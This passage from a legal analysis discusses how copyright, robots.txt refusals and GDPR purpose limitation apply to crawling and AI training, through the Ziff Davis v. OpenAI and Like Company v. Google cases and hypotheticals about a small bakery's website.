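This distinction matters because copyright owners cannot opt out of research mining. A research body can lawfully copy pictures even when their owners have refused mining, and then publish a dataset that links to them. If a commercial developer could treat the dataset's lawful origin as permission for its own use, a refusal under Article 4(3) would lose much of its effect.

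A Munich court's approach in a later case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised suggests how to avoid this. The court treated creating the training material, training the model and later using it as separate phases (Mondaq). Under this approach, each company needs a legal basis for what it does itself.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

US law has no general rule that lets copyright owners reserve their works against mining, so Ziff Davis tried to give its robots.txt refusal legal force through section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Such a measure must normally require something before it gives access, such as a password, a key or a process that the copyright owner has authorised.

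OpenAI and the media publisher Ziff Davis disagreed about whether robots.txt instructions are a binding technical measure or directions that a crawler can ignore, according to Mealey's *Point Of Robots.txt Focus In Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

In December 2025, the federal court in New York compared robots.txt to a lawn sign and sided with OpenAI. MLex's *In loss for web publishers, US judge deems robots.txt weak* presents the ruling as a defeat for publishers that want to hold AI companies to account. The result follows from how the protocol works, since a crawler can ignore the file without bypassing a barrier.

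A login clearly meets the test better. A server that rejects requests labeled as GPTBot is a harder case, because it withholds the page but a crawler can easily get past it by using another name.

The ruling concerned a law against breaking digital locks and did not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the articles or training on them. A robots.txt refusal could still help a publisher prove that OpenAI knew of its objection, which may matter because US courts can award higher damages for wilful infringement.

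The same line in robots.txt can have different legal effects depending on where it is applied. In the EU, it may end a company's right to mine the page. In New York, it doesn't count as an access control, and a court still has to decide whether the company's copying was fair use.

### Like Company v. Google

The first generative-AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice concerns grounding more than training. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which runs free, ad-supported news sites, sued Google over answers from Gemini. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. The Court of Justice heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

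In the publisher's example, one of its sites had reported that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a 25-metre-long pool and criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General advise the judges on how to decide a case, but their opinions do not bind the court. The court has not yet given its judgment.

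#### Training

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also didn't consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the right in this case covers. He still gave his view that the mining exception generally permits training, but warned in the introduction that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

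If the court agrees with him, European publishers will depend on the reservation rule to keep their work out of training. Article 4 itself would give little protection to a site that wanted to object but left no valid reservation.

#### Chatbot answers

The Advocate General treats grounding differently. EU law gives press publishers a right over online uses of their publications, separate from copyright in individual articles. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, a chatbot may infringe this right if it reaches an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It may also infringe the right if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, though it is free to repeat the facts.

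According to Rijo, the dolphin summary did not appear to meet this test. The invented pool may even have helped Google, since an answer full of made-up details copies little of its source. This is bad for readers, but a right over expression was never meant to guarantee accuracy.

Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly agree to their use in chatbots. Szpunar rejected this because Google uses the same bots for search and for the chatbot, and blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines" (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). The US court in *Meltwater* had also refused to infer a licence when a site did not block crawlers, but Szpunar directly addressed the problem of one crawler with two uses.

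Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent that use credibly and effectively. These conditions closely match two of the grounds above, benefit and the ability to prevent harm. Neither depends on whether the provider promised publishers anything.

A second opinion from Szpunar, on 19 November, about a Belgian law on payments to publishers, supports treating a new use separately. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that when an online service reuses an article the publisher has already put online, the reuse is a separate act covered by the publisher's exclusive right, and the publisher must remain able to refuse it.

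Schrepel, a competition scholar, thinks the Google opinion overestimates what publishers can do with that right. Szpunar wrote that the ability to block scraping and to sue over recognisable answers gives publishers a "strong bargaining position". But he also accepted that a site that blocks Google's bots could lose its place in search. Schrepel points out that a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another, while the publisher risks losing most of its readers. He counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of which had no source.

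This criticism seems right about any site that can't separate the two uses, and weaker where Google's new Search Console control is available.

The bakery would get little help from this case in any event, because its page about sourdough starters almost certainly isn't part of a press publication. A press publication has to be a mainly journalistic collection that informs the public, such as a newspaper or magazine. The bakery's owner would have to rely on ordinary copyright, which protects the wording of the page but not the method for keeping a starter alive.

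### A rule made for changed purposes

Data protection law deals directly with changes of use, which copyright law mostly leaves open. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. They may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

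Article 6(4) of the GDPR explains how to judge whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose when the new use isn't based on the person's consent or a specific law. For example, a customer might comment on a bakery's website, under her own name, that its bread suits her coeliac disease. A crawler operator copies the comment for search and later wants to train a model on it.

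| What the operator must consider | The customer's comment |
|---|---|
| The link between the old and new purposes | Search directs people to the comment, but training absorbs it into a model |
| The context in which it collected the data | She was writing to other customers and has no relationship with the operator |
| The nature of the data | It concerns her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly |
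| The possible consequences for her | A model might repeat it, or attach it to someone with the same name |
| The safeguards | The operator could remove names and health details before training |

Most of these factors count against the new use here, but they aren't simply added up, and good safeguards could change the answer. The operator would have an easier case if the page gave only the bakery owner's name and business telephone number.

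The GDPR makes the organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose responsible for the change. Before it starts, the organisation must judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and it generally has to inform people. A customer who left a comment on a website does not have to keep checking whether someone has found a new use for it. An organisation that got the data indirectly may skip individual notice if it would take disproportionate effort, so a company with comments from millions of websites may only have to publish the information.

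#### Where purpose limitation stops

The sourdough instructions are not personal data, so the GDPR does not restrict what an operator does with them. Purpose limitation also protects the customer, not the bakery. If she doesn't mind a company training on her comment, the bakery can't use the rule to object.

A company that crawled for training from the beginning also doesn't have to pass the Article 6(4) test, because its purpose has not changed. It still needs a lawful basis for processing the data and has to respect people's other rights.

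Dataset publishers are a harder case. The purpose "for anyone who wants it" could cover almost any later use of an archive, and if that counted as a specified purpose, purpose limitation would mean very little. A developer who downloads the archive becomes responsible under the GDPR for their own processing and can't simply adopt the publisher's reasons. However, the GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

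Sites also have duties to the people who appear on their pages. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held the operator of an online marketplace responsible for processing personal data in the advertisements it published, according to International Democracy Watch's *EU*, a list of the court's press releases. A social network that admits every crawler may therefore have to answer to its members for exposing their data, even if it also has complaints about the crawlers.

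### An operator that adds training to a search crawler

Suppose NovaBot has collected the bakery's pages for search since 2024, and its operator starts training on them in 2027. The operator chose the new use, knows about it and profits from it. It can also prevent unwanted training more easily than the sites can. If its documentation described NovaBot as a search crawler, it arguably led site owners to expect that their pages would be used only for search. These are all grounds for holding the operator responsible.

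EU copyright law is easier for the operator to satisfy. If the bakery hasn't reserved its rights against mining, the mining exception probably covers the training, and the operator doesn't have to show that the bakery expected it. If the bakery has reserved those rights, the operator can't rely on the old Allow line for NovaBot still being in place, because permission to fetch a page for search doesn't cancel a separate refusal of mining.

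Copies made before the refusal raise a harder question. The operator will argue that it made them lawfully for a form of mining and may keep them as long as it needs them. The bakery will argue that training involves making new copies, so a reservation in force at the time of training should count. The bakery's argument looks stronger if the operator prepares a new training set in 2027 than if it finished one in 2026.

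An operator should give notice of a new use even where the law lets it proceed without doing so. It should also let sites refuse that use without affecting how they appear in search, and exclude older copies of pages from sites that object. The UK competition regulator already requires Google to do part of this, but most operators don't have to.

### A developer that trains on somebody else's archive

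Suppose a developer downloads a 2019 web archive in 2027 and finds the bakery's page in it. The bakery reserved its pages against training in 2023. The archive's publisher obeyed the robots.txt file it found in 2019 and couldn't have known the bakery would refuse training four years later.

The publisher's good conduct doesn't excuse the developer. The developer has chosen to train a model, expects to benefit, and is the only party still able to keep the page out of the model. It has made the bakery no promise, but a rule that depended on promises would achieve little, because the easiest way for developers to avoid duties to sites would be to avoid contact with them.

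It is uncertain whether the developer should respect refusals made after the page was crawled. The IETF's draft ties a usage preference to the moment a crawler fetched the page, so the 2019 copy carries none. Under Article 4(3), however, the developer makes its own copy when it downloads the archive in 2027, and by then the bakery has reserved its rights. Using the download date protects owners better and requires the developer to check each site's current robots.txt file. That check will occasionally give the wrong answer when a domain has changed hands, as it did for the Internet Archive.

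How easily a developer can check for refusals depends on the form of the dataset. LAION's largest dataset contains links rather than pictures, as Kim and colleagues note, so anyone training on it has to fetch each picture from its site and can read the site's robots.txt file at the same time. Common Crawl supplies the pages themselves, so a developer can build a training set without contacting any websites and has to check for refusals separately.

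A responsible developer would keep a record of where and when the publisher collected each page, check for current refusals before training, and apply any removal list the publisher provides. The publisher has smaller duties. It should record the preferences it found, pass them on with the pages, and tell users when an owner later objects, but it can't reasonably guarantee that thousands of users it doesn't know will comply.

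Checking billions of addresses may be a serious burden for a university group with little money. Dataset publishers could reduce it by running the check once and sharing the results. This wouldn't excuse a large company from checking for itself, particularly if the shared results were out of date.

### A site that never updated its file

Suppose the bakery's robots.txt file still has the same two lines that allowed every crawler in 2010. The owner has never heard of GPTBot, doesn't read industry news and has no view about AI training, though she might well have one if somebody explained it to her.

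There is a good case for leaving the burden of objecting with the site owner. Only she can decide what she wants, and nobody else can find out without asking her. Mining the web has public benefits, from translation tools to medical research, that would be much harder to obtain if millions of owners had to reply to an email first. Many would never reply, including some who would have been pleased to help. Large companies could afford to seek permission or buy licences, while small ones and universities might have to give up. An opt-out also gives everyone a rule they can apply in advance. EU lawmakers chose an opt-out, and the shared training group should make objecting easier.

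The argument against making the site owner responsible for objecting is that she can't object to a use she has never heard of. Companies that know about the use benefit from her silence, so they have little reason to explain it clearly if the burden is hers. She would also have to learn about and refuse each new kind of use, and a late refusal can't undo training. The burden is heaviest for the owners least able to carry it, since even the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked were slow to respond.

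It is reasonable to ask a site owner to state a preference if she has had notice, a standard way to refuse and enough time, and if refusing doesn't reduce her site's visibility in search. A newspaper that ignores three months' warning under those conditions has little cause for complaint. But it isn't reasonable to make a bakery monitor every crawler operator for changes it can't see. Keeping track of those changes is the responsibility of the companies making them and, for archived pages, of whoever decides to train on them.

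Some sites have nobody left to receive a notice. If a retired baker's website stays online for years after the shop has closed, the lack of an objection does not show whether the baker consents. EU law may still allow companies to train on the site, and the baker may lose little, since the site no longer needs to attract customers. But people who signed the shop's old guestbook may still be alive, and if so, the GDPR protects their data whether or not anyone maintains the site.
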